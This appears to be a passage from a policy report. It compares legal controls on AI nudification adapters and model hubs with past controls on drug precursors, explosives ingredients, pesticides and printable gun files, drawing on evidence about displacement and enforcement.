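The European Commission has been scrutinising Hugging Face since the French referral in July 2026. It is unclear how far this has gone, and the Commission's powers may be limited because under the DSA it mainly supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, well short of that, although the threshold also counts visitors without accounts. A national regulator takes the lead on platforms below the threshold.

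If Hugging Face crossed the threshold, the Commission could designate it a very large platform. The company would then have to assess the risks its service creates, including those from Spaces, and take steps to reduce them without waiting for complaints. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The DSA forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything they store, but requiring them to check image-editing apps would be much narrower.

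### One adapter under each law

The five rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it acts on | Covers sexual images of adults? | Covers keeping a tool at home? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | Model hubs | Mostly not | No | Since December 2024 |
| UK section 72 | Tools for CSAM | No | Yes | Not by 25 August 2026 |
| UK section 99 | Nudification tools | Yes | No | Since 29 June 2026 |
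| EU Article 5 | AI systems | Yes | No | Since 2 December 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Published images | Yes | No | Removal duty since May 2026 |

Suppose a man trains an adapter on 20 ordinary photographs of a colleague and uploads it to a hub as "test-v2", with no description or sample pictures. Other people learn what it is from a private chat group and use it to make sexual images of her.

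In Australia, the standard would not specifically require the hub to act, because the woman in the photographs is an adult. She could complain under the hub's own rules on consent. If she were 15, the uploader would have broken the terms by taking no steps to prevent misuse, and the hub would have to act once it knew. Until then, its systems for deterring misuse would probably miss the file, since there is no text for a keyword search to find.

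In England, the case against him would depend on the circumstances. A reasonable person who saw only the file would take it for a portrait tool, but not if they had also seen him advertise it in the chat group. In that case, he could face up to three years in prison. The people who downloaded it would commit no offence by keeping it. However, if the subject were 15 and section 72 were in force, they could be guilty of possession, provided he had made the adapter for that purpose and they had cause to suspect it. The hub would not be liable until somebody told it about the adapter.

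In the EU, Article 5 probably wouldn't apply to him, because he supplied an adapter and did so as a private person. Data protection law may give his colleague a better argument. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered when an AI model contains personal data. One of its examples was a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it. An adapter trained to reproduce one woman's face is very similar. If it contains her personal data, she could demand its deletion without proving that anyone meant to make sexual images. The household exemption in EU privacy law wouldn't help him, because he made the file public.

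A woman whose likeness an adapter reproduces has to find the adapter before these measures can help her, and she is much more likely to find a picture made with it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would let her have the picture removed from a site the Act covers, but a picture doesn't normally show which file produced it, and somebody could make another the same day. Civitai bans all likenesses of real people, so its moderators don't have to decide what an adapter is for, but they would still have to work out that one named "test-v2" depicts a real person.

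### Vague terms

The main terms in these laws are open to interpretation: "appropriate steps" in Australia, a "reasonable person" in Britain and "reasonable measures" in the EU. This ambiguity is most concerning in section 99, which carries a prison sentence, doesn't require proof of intent and makes defendants prove that they took reasonable precautions.

The British government defended shifting the burden of proof to the defendant in a human-rights memorandum, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). It argued that prosecutors must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made or supplied the tool and that a reasonable person would recognise what it was for, and that defendants know best what precautions they took.

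That answer is convincing for a company with engineers and records, but less so for a student who publishes an image model and can't predict what a jury would expect. Published examples of what does and doesn't count would help a lot. The vagueness of Australia's standard is easier to accept because the risk falls on companies and the penalty is financial. The standard also lists factors for judging what is appropriate, including the seriousness of the material and the scale and reach of the service.

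### Research and testing

A ban on possession could put researchers at legal risk if they download abusive models to study them. Section 72 has defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and the media regulator Ofcom, but a researcher would have to prove that one applied. The Act also lets a minister permit organisations to hold these tools for purposes such as testing. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says approved organisations will also be able to check models' protections against extreme pornography and NCII.

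This permission removes an obstacle for developers and hubs, which can't lawfully test for CSAM directly in most countries. But the government decides who may test, and independent critics may wait longer for approval than large companies do. The harm to research should still be modest, since neither Hawkins and colleagues' count of deepfake models nor AI Forensics' study of users' requests involved generating images.

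### Sites and users abroad

Foreign suppliers are the hardest problem for all three approaches. The British offences extend to UK nationals and companies acting abroad, but not to a foreigner who uploads a file to a foreign site. Australian and EU rules apply to foreign services with local users, but an anonymous archive with no assets in either place can ignore a fine. Forum users moved to one large archive after hubs deleted models, so stricter rules for hubs will probably send more people there.

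Supporters can reply that most people use a few well-known companies with money and reputations to lose, as Hugging Face's new terms suggest. That is a fair argument about casual users, but the ban on possession is more promising for determined ones because it applies wherever the supplier is. Once section 72 is in force, someone in England who possesses a model made to produce CSAM would commit the same offence whether they got it from Hugging Face or a foreign archive, though the police would still have to find the model.

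## Drug precursors: methamphetamine and fentanyl

Governments have dealt with foreign suppliers and easily replaced ingredients in the drug trade since the 1980s. Methamphetamine and fentanyl are made from chemicals instead of a crop, and many of those chemicals also have lawful uses. Controls on the chemicals have sometimes disrupted the drug market within months, but producers have usually found another source. Researchers have measured how long that took for methamphetamine.

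### How the controls work

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking has two lists of chemicals, with stricter rules for the first. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a UN body, recommends additions, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on them, and governments then write the controls into national law. Before a listed chemical leaves a country, the exporting government can notify the importing one through an INCB website. According to Channel Africa, more than 190 countries and territories used this system in 2025 for over 34,000 planned shipments.

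National laws regulate traders and, in some countries, shoppers. Under a US law that took effect in 1989, chemical companies must keep sales records, report questionable deals and give 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. Officials can inspect the records, suspend shipments and disqualify customers (Giommoni, 2024, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*).

The United States limits purchases of some cold medicines because they contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also one of the two main ingredients of methamphetamine. Since 2006 shops have had to keep these medicines behind the counter or locked away, check each buyer's photo identification and record the sale. A customer can buy at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month.

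Making pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, the main ingredients of methamphetamine, takes a large industrial plant. Only nine factories in the world made them when the *Oregonian* investigated the trade, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

### The American action of 1995

In mid-1995 the US authorities shut down companies that were diverting ingredients to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market before and after. The effects were among the largest that anyone has measured for a drug control:

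| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Complete within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

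Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital practice probably does not explain the decline. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The 50% fall in hospital admissions overstates the total benefit because it describes the peak. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, point out that the benefit depends on the whole area under the curve. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the effect shrank in a straight line from 50% to nothing over 18 months:

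½ × 0.50 × 18 months = 4.5 months

Closing a few companies would then have prevented a quarter of the admissions that hospitals would otherwise have seen in that time, or about four and a half months' worth, which is still a large benefit.

### The dispute over the federal laws

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu studied hospital admissions over the same period and found that they fell by 48% in California, 52% in Nevada and 71% in Arizona. They attributed the fall to a different cause, a federal law of August 1995 that extended the controls to ephedrine tablets. The closures and the law came so close together that before-and-after data can't separate their effects. The quick recovery is slightly better explained by the closures, since producers could look for new suppliers whereas the law stayed in force, although producers can also learn to evade a law.

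Cunningham and Liu found large falls after the 1989 law and another in 1997 as well, though not after one in 1996. Reuter and Caulkins compared these results with other data and found mixed support:

- After the 1989 law, emergency-room mentions of heroin and marijuana fell by about a third. Marijuana doesn't need precursor chemicals, so something else was probably reducing admissions too.
- In 1995 the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine was 36%, down from 41% the year before, and it fell to 29% in 1996. National price data showed no increase in 1995, but they may have missed a brief rise that Dobkin and Nicosia found in California.
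- After the 1997 law, positive tests among people under arrest fell in only one of the five western cities with the highest rates.

The studies disagree less about how long the effects lasted. According to Reuter and Caulkins, Cunningham and Liu's own data showed that the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months.

Each law also exempted some products, and producers moved to those. The 1989 law covered bulk powder but not tablets, the 1995 law covered tablets containing only ephedrine, and the laws of 1996 and 1997 covered most other products but not blister packs. By 2004 producers were often using cold medicine from ordinary shops, and the states began to restrict it.

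### Fewer laboratories but no less use

Thirty-five states limited sales of these medicines between 2004 and 2006. The laws started at different times, which allowed Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, to compare states that already had a law with states that didn't. Their basic equation is

Y = βL + α + γ + ε

Y is the number of laboratories that police discovered in a state in one month. L is 1 if the state had a law and 0 if it didn't, α is the state's usual level, γ is the national level that month, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. β is the effect of the law. A fall that happened in every state at once is included in γ, so it isn't counted as part of β.

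The laws reduced the monthly number of laboratories by about 5, or 36%, from an average of 13.9. Small and medium-sized laboratories accounted for most of the fall. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that domestic production capacity fell by 26%.

The estimate is based only on laboratories that police found. It is probably too low, because shops' sales records led some police forces to laboratories they might otherwise have missed.

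Dobkin and colleagues found no matching change in methamphetamine use. Workplace drug tests, hospital drug tests and drug arrests showed no clear effect, and neither did the price, which averaged $49 a gram. Purity rose slightly, if anything. They conclude that users probably switched to methamphetamine from outside their state, much of it from Mexico.

The laws could not have reduced supply very much in any case. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that laboratories below its largest size class made only 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. If the laws cut that by 26%, the loss was

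0.35 × 0.26 ≈ 9% of the total supply

even if nobody replaced it. The workplace tests could rule out a fall in use of more than about 10%. Finding no change therefore doesn't prove that imports filled the gap.

Freylejer and Orr (2023) provide more direct evidence of that. They estimated that the controls raised domestic producers' costs by 114% to 190%. Imports' share of the market rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% in areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in those farthest away. These figures come from a review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* The switch to Mexican methamphetamine removed 62% to 83% of the effect that the controls would otherwise have had on prices. This percentage is not quite the same as d, the measure of displacement used earlier, because it is based on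 prices instead of quantities, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify the same problem.

Freylejer and Orr found that prices rose by 30% to 55%, depending on the distance from the border, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found no increase. Both results are consistent with imports replacing much of the lost production.

The laws still benefited people living near home laboratories by reducing the number of these sites, which produce toxic waste and can catch fire. But they burdened shops and people buying cold medicine. A later study by d'Este found that burglary, theft and assault rose by about 3% after the state laws, so fewer laboratories may not have meant less crime.

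### How production moved to Mexico

The DEA has described the same years as a success. In its official history, it reports that seizures of very large American laboratories fell by 93% between 2002 and 2007, and that positive workplace tests halved between 2005 and 2007. It attributes this to its enforcement work and partnerships with Mexico (DEA, 2026). But many of the largest laboratories had moved to Mexico, and the number of laboratories had started to fall before most of the state laws took effect.

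The fall in use seems to have been real, since the share of hospital patients testing positive also stopped rising in late 2005 and was back to its 2002 level by the end of 2007. But use fell across the country, so comparing states does not show that the state laws caused the fall. Some large retailers had planned to restrict sales nationwide from about August 2005, which could have hidden an effect of the laws. Dobkin and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 22 states that acted earlier, and again found fewer laboratories but no change in use.

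Mexico's own controls are a more likely cause. It began restricting pseudoephedrine imports in November 2005. In March 2007 it acted against a company accused of importing the chemical illegally and seized more than $200 million in cash. Afterwards, treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45%. Admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol hardly changed.

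Mexico banned pseudoephedrine and ephedrine for almost all purposes in 2008. The ban was much broader than the action against one company but had far less effect. Treatment admissions fell by 15% in Mexico, and the American indicators didn't change.

One reason may be that producers were already switching ingredients. By 2010 most of the methamphetamine in the United States came from a process that starts with a different chemical, phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. This process suits large-scale production and gives a purer drug, so the controls helped to replace many small producers with fewer, larger and more efficient ones. *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* reports that deaths from stimulants of this type rose by more than 250% between 2008 and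 2015.

American home production also recovered for a time. Police recorded 15,256 laboratory incidents in 2010, and the number didn't fall to about 3,000 until 2017, according to NIDA, the US government's drug research institute. Some producers got round the purchase limits by buying small amounts from many shops.

UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the UN drug office's 2026 world report, describes methamphetamine producers' growing reliance on P2P-related chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After some of these chemicals came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors authorities seized in 2024.

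Seizures of the finished drug tripled between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85% and the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94%. Some countries now define a laboratory more narrowly, but UNODC also links the fall in laboratories to larger sites and to production moving to places with weaker controls. The number of dismantled laboratories would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether a government's policy was working.

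### Fentanyl after China's 2019 ban

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that the United States seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*. Chemists could make slight variants faster than governments could ban them. In 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration, China put the whole class of fentanyl substances under legal control, including variants nobody had made yet.

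The direct trade almost stopped, and US authorities have since detected hardly any fentanyl coming straight from China. Chinese suppliers sold the ingredients instead, and Mexican criminal groups used them to make fentanyl, which they smuggled into the US along their existing drug routes. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, kept rising and reached 76,000 in 2023, four years after the ban.

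Controls on the ingredients have followed the same pattern. UN member states put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, and the total was still seven in May 2026. Suppliers responded to the earliest listings by shipping alternatives that were not yet listed, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. Mexico controls eight precursors and watches more than a dozen others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico’s Role*.

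A list of named chemicals will always lag behind suppliers who can change their product, and the five years between the first two rounds gave them plenty of time to do so. INCB has tried to shorten the delay in two ways. Its notification system also covers shipments of uncontrolled chemicals that producers have used to make drugs. Its watchlist for governments and industry is defined broadly enough to cover common derivatives of a listed chemical (INCB, in a 2025 presentation). The watchlist works a little like China's class-wide ban, but companies use it voluntarily.

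In March 2025 the notification system stopped three tons of a precursor that had only recently come under the convention, according to UN Ukraine. The UN estimated that producers could have made 1.6 billion lethal doses from it (Mishra, 2026, *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal doses*). The interception shows that a new listing can work quickly once customs officers know what to look for. The number of doses is a poor guide to how many deaths the interception prevented, because the buyers may have found another shipment.

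Shipping records suggest that traffickers can often adapt to controls on precursor chemicals. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, analysed shipments of suspect chemicals to Mexico from January 2020 to April 2026. The total volume stayed broadly stable, but the routes, exporters, importers and types of chemical all changed.

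### Did the fentanyl trade suffer a supply shock?

Deaths from fentanyl began to fall in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third, or over 25,000 deaths a year. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026), Vangelov and colleagues argue that a major disruption of supply could explain much of the fall.

Bloomberg Government's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that combined US and Canadian government data with discussions among Reddit users. The study found that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker at about the time overdose deaths started to fall. Deaths also fell sharply in Canada. The two countries have different health systems and police forces, so a change in the supply of fentanyl ingredients to both is a natural explanation.

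There is better evidence for a shortage than for its cause. Vangelov and colleagues write only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Some coverage left out this uncertainty, including the headline of Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026), although the article itself says "may have".

Some of the possible causes came too late to have started the fall, which began in the middle of 2023. China and Mexico set up a working group on precursors later that year, and their presidents met that November, according to Mexico News Daily's *China tightens exports of fentanyl precursor chemicals to Mexico*. These steps could still have deepened the shortage. The stable volume of shipments to Mexico may not contradict a shortage, since the shipping data include chemicals for other drugs, and a fall in fentanyl ingredients could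 fail to show in the total.

There are several other explanations for the fall in deaths. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, emphasises wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, along with other health services and safer habits among users. Its writer calls the *Science* paper "excellent" but treats a temporary shortage as only one possible contributor. Filter, a magazine that covers drug policy, mentions the possibility that many people at greatest risk had already died.

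None of these would make the fentanyl on sale weaker, so they don't explain all the evidence, but they could still account for much of the fall in deaths. If deaths fell mainly because many high-risk users had already died, they should have fallen first in the places that fentanyl reached first, which researchers can check.

The fall in deaths has also lasted longer than the 1995 disruption. Deaths were still falling in January 2026, two and a half years after the peak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Either fentanyl producers have found it unusually hard to replace what they lost, or something besides the shortage is keeping deaths down.

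### Which controls had the largest effects

The evidence supports a limited but useful conclusion. Precursor controls can have large effects, though these are often temporary, and they work best when a few suppliers serve most of the market and the authorities act suddenly. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls, on heroin and cocaine as well as methamphetamine, and judged 14 of them effective:

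| What the control acted on | Controls studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| A company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |

Several of the retail laws count as effective only because they reduced the number of laboratories, so the difference between wholesale and retail controls is probably larger than these numbers show. Mississippi's prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine, for example, cut laboratory seizures by at least half but didn't change the price of methamphetamine.

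The two company closures are a very small sample, and researchers tend to study dramatic events. The closures had an advantage over a new law because they came without warning. A law usually gives producers months to stockpile or find a substitute. A sudden closure leaves them short until they find a new industrial supplier, whereas Civitai's users only needed to upload their copies of the deleted adapters elsewhere.

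Some effects have lasted for years. In 2006 the United States controlled sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers could use in place of a chemical the country had restricted in 1989. The price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over the next five to eight years. Giommoni warns that the team behind these findings has tended to overlook other explanations for sudden changes in drug markets. If the result is right, a control's effects can last when it also covers the most obvious substitute.

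## Explosives ingredients and pesticides: limits on individual buyers

Drug precursor controls mostly target people who trade in bulk. Someone who runs a model at home is more like someone buying a single bottle of a chemical from a shop. Governments restrict those buyers too, mainly to prevent homemade bombs and suicides. Bombings are so rare that it's hard to tell whether the rules work. Suicides are far more common, and studies of pesticide bans provide some of the best evidence on whether restricting an ingredient works.

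### Europe's rules on explosives ingredients

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which has applied since February 2021, covers 18 chemicals. Private individuals may not buy, import, keep or use nine of them above a set concentration. Hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, is limited to 12%. Countries may license individuals to have stronger versions of four of the nine, up to a higher limit (35% for hydrogen peroxide). Anyone can buy the other nine chemicals, such as the acetone in nail-polish remover, but sellers must report suspicious purchases of any of the 18.

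Before granting a licence, officials consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. The seller then checks the licence and the buyer's identity at every sale. Farmers and businesses don't need a licence, but they have to tell the seller who they are and what they want the chemical for.

Shops and online marketplaces must report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, even if they refused the sale. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or won't show identification. Every country must have a contact point that takes reports day and night.

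According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), seventeen countries had a ban with no licences in November 2025. They include Norway, which applies the rules although it is not an EU member. Another eight countries licensed at least one chemical. Britain also uses licences, under the Poisons Act 1972. Its scheme covers some poisons as well as explosives ingredients, and keeping a restricted chemical without a licence can lead to two years in prison.

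A limit on a chemical's concentration still lets sellers offer a useful product, and a laboratory can check whether they comply. Filtering a model's training data, the closest equivalent for AI, is much harder to check.

### Measuring the effect on attacks

An earlier version of the EU law took effect in September 2014. According to a European Parliament summary of the Commission's 2017 review, it reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and increased the number of suspicious transactions reported. Neither result shows that attacks fell. Reports can rise because there are more plots, or because shopkeepers have learned where to report suspicious transactions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) acknowledged that people were still using the chemicals to make explosives.

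The Commission lists five attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green in London, and Lyon. All five happened while the earlier law was in force, but nobody knows how many other would-be bombers it deterred.

A simple calculation shows how hard it would be to detect an improvement. Suppose that Europe normally has one such attack a year, and that it has only two in the five years after a new law. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing two or fewer when the law has no effect is

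e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2) ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. A fall of more than half could therefore easily be luck. Comparing countries that ban the chemicals with countries that license them would be a natural test, but each has too few attacks.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined the same problem in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018). Their committee found that federal controls largely missed sales to private individuals, in shops and online. It compared bans, licences and purchase registers but did not find any of them clearly best. It recommended more support for voluntary measures and more rigorous analysis of any mandatory ones.

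The EU law required the European Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026. In a counter-terrorism plan published that month, the Commission reported that it was still reviewing the law and that extremists remained interested in homemade explosives. The revised law may also cover other high-risk chemicals, according to europalov.no's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation.

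A rule that imposes a fairly small burden may still be worth having without proof that it works, because one bomb can kill dozens of people. But these laws are weak evidence that restricting ingredients works in general.

### The warning before the 2011 attacks in Norway

On 22 July 2011 a man killed eight people with a bomb at government offices in Oslo, then killed 69 more at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Norway's security police, PST, had received his name months earlier.

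The warning came from Global Shield, an international customs programme that tracks trade in chemicals used for bombs. Norwegian customs officers searched foreign payment records and found a list of people who had bought from a Polish company that sold such chemicals. The finance ministry later told Norway's parliament that customs sent PST the list, with his name on it, on 3 December 2010. A customs official gave the date as March, according to the Canadian news channel CP24. PST decided not to investigate, and later said that the purchase was legal and that it had too little information to act on.

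The 22 July Commission (2012), which the government set up to examine the attacks, found that PST had weak routines for handling tips. Staff usually checked an unknown name only against PST's own files and police records before deciding whether to pursue it. The customs tip also included concerns from Norway's civil-protection agency and postal service, but PST didn't connect them.

The law made it harder for customs officers and PST to cooperate. An officer who found something disturbing in a traveller's luggage needed stronger grounds for suspicion to report it to PST than PST needed to use listening devices.

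A confidential US customs report suggested that better coordination between police and customs could have prevented the attacks, according to newsinenglish.no's *‘Attacks could have been prevented’* (2011). But the 22 July Commission concluded only that PST could have become aware of the man, and found no grounds for saying that it "could and should have averted the attacks". That seems the fairer judgement, since one lawful purchase is little evidence of what the buyer intends. The Commission did find that the bombing itself could have been prevented if the government had put into effect the security measures it had already adopted for its offices.

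The man had also registered a farming business, which let him buy fertiliser legally. Today's EU ban on private buyers would not automatically have applied to him, but a seller would have had to ask about his business and consider whether the purchase made sense.

The EU law gives sellers 24 hours to make a report but sets no deadline for the police to act on it. Countries must tell the Commission how many reports they receive each year, but they don't have to say how many the police investigated. Australia's rules for model hubs are better in this respect because the regulator can require a hub to explain what it did about the breaches it found.

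### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka and South Korea

Pesticides have been a common means of suicide in farming areas of Asia, where many households keep them. Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose eightfold between 1950 and 1995, to 47 deaths per 100,000 people. By 1995 the government had restricted the import and sale of the most toxic class of pesticides, and it banned another toxic product in 1998.

*The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell et al., 2007) examined whether causes other than pesticide regulations could explain changes in the suicide rate from 1975 to 2005. The rate had halved by 2005, and there were 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. Trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse and divorce did not explain the fall, nor did the civil war. The study covered one country and had no comparison group, so it can't rule out every other explanation.

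Sri Lanka phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. Knipe and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to see what followed:

| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 | −4.3 |
| By other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | 18.3 | 14.3 | −4.0 |

If other methods would otherwise have stayed level, then d, the displaced share, was only

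0.2 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 0.05

The true figure is higher if deaths by other methods would have fallen without the bans. But displacement on the scale seen in the drug trade would show up clearly in these numbers.

South Korea withdrew its approval of one highly toxic herbicide in 2011 and banned its sale in 2012. Cha and colleagues (2016), in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, found that pesticide suicides fell from 5.26 to 2.67 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2013. Based on earlier trends, they estimated that the measures cut the 2013 rate by 37%, or about 847 deaths. The drop in pesticide suicides accounted for 56% of the fall in all suicides. Suicides by other methods also fell, so there is no sign that people switched to them. The measures did not reduce crop yields.

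Researchers have found similar results in most other countries they have studied. The 2017 review *Prevention of suicide with regulations aimed at restricting access to highly hazardous pesticides*, by Gunnell and colleagues, found that pesticide suicides fell after national bans in five of six countries, all but Greece, and that total suicides fell in three of those five. The evidence was weaker for rules that, like the explosives rules, kept a product on sale but limited who could buy it.

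### When the substitute is less deadly

The bans did not have to prevent suicide attempts to save lives. Roberts and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of pesticide regulation on acute poisoning deaths in Sri Lanka*, found that hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning rose in the early 1990s while the share of patients who died fell. Counting attempts alone would have missed the benefit. The earlier formula for displacement therefore needs a measure of harm:

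deaths prevented = R × (h₁ − d × h₂)

Here R is the number of attempts that no longer involve the banned product, h₁ is the chance that an attempt with that product is fatal, and h₂ is the same chance for whatever replaces it. If everyone switches, d is 1, but deaths still fall if h₂ is lower than h₁. Most of the people saved this way do not later die by suicide. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens et al., 2002) reviewed follow-up studies and found that more than nine in ten people who survived self-harm had not died by suicide many years later.

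The benefit of a restriction can be lost if people switch to another dangerous product. After the 1995 restrictions, Sri Lankan farmers turned to another toxic pesticide. Roberts and colleagues found that deaths from the substitute rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. The government then banned it too, and deaths from it fell to three within three years.

For AI models, the result depends on how good the substitutes are. A re-uploaded adapter is identical to the one a hub deleted, so each use that moves to the copy does the same harm (h₂ = h₁). But someone who loses access to a strong hacking model and switches to a weaker one may do less damage.

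### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in connection with street crime. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. Across 574 observations of possible side effects, crime had shifted in 26% and the benefits had spread beyond the original target in 27%. The benefits probably spread partly because offenders don't know exactly where a scheme ends.

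Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the size of the shift with the size of the benefit. The usual measure is the weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = (change in B/C) ÷ (change in A/C)

A is crime in the protected area, B is crime in the area around it, and C is crime in a control area farther away. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area and rise from 50 to 58 next door, while the control area stays at 200:

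(58/200 − 50/200) ÷ (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.04 ÷ (−0.20) = −0.2

The minus sign indicates displacement, and in this example a fifth of the prevented burglaries moved to the nearby area. A positive result would mean the benefit had spread. Guerette and Bowers found that when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

The 26% is the share of observations in which displacement appeared, so it doesn't mean that 26% of crime moved. It is also a poor guide to model hubs, because users can easily switch to another website, while a burglar may not know the next neighbourhood or want to travel there.

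### Casual and determined users

Small obstacles work best on people who act on impulse. Eddleston and colleagues (2006) interviewed 268 hospital patients for *Choice of Poison for Intentional Self-Poisoning in Rural Sri Lanka*. More than half had acted within half an hour of deciding to harm themselves, and most had used whatever was available. A delay of a few hours can be enough for such a crisis to pass.

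However, an obstacle works only if it is in place when someone tries to get the material. *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning in rural Asia* (Pearson et al., 2017) reports a randomised trial of lockable pesticide boxes in 180 Sri Lankan villages. Over three years there were 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the villages with boxes and 641 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike a national ban, a box helps only if the household keeps it locked, and it does nothing about pesticides in shops or neighbours' homes.

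Organised suppliers can overcome much larger obstacles than individual buyers because they spread the work over many customers. If finding a new source takes 100 hours, a supplier with 10,000 customers spends 36 seconds on each, while someone who wants the product once has to spend the full 100 hours. It was therefore worthwhile for drug producers to find new chemicals and move production to Mexico. A person who spends months planning a bombing has no customers, but is willing to put in far more effort than an impulsive buyer.

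Suppliers can also restore access for casual users, who then face no obstacle. This didn't happen on a large scale with the banned pesticides. Farmers could protect their crops with other products, so there was little demand for smuggled ones, and selling to people in a suicidal crisis makes little money. With AI models, unpaid volunteers already restore access by repackaging uncensored models or re-uploading deleted adapters.

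Casual users are easier to deter when they depend on a company-run service, such as a free web app for editing photographs. A filter on such a service would apply to every visitor by default, which would make it more like a pesticide ban than a lockable box for storing pesticides.

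## Printable gun files and unfinished gun parts

A printable gun resembles an open-weight model more closely than a pesticide does, because its design is a computer file that anyone can copy for free and use at home with a 3D printer. Printed guns usually have no serial number, so police can't trace them to a buyer. The same is true of guns assembled from kits of unfinished parts, and police call both kinds "ghost guns". American governments have tried to control the files, the kits and, since 2026, the printers.

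### The first printable pistol

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the US State Department demanded that it take them down, because posting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times. Copies stayed on file-sharing sites, much as repackaged copies of an AI model stay available after the original is removed.

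Defense Distributed sued the government, which settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish its gun files. Several states went to court to stop this, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan. New Jersey's attorney general had also threatened legal action. According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the dispute that followed, the company adapted by taking the files off its website and, from August to November 2018, mailing them to customers on memory sticks and cards.

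That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it now refuses everyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

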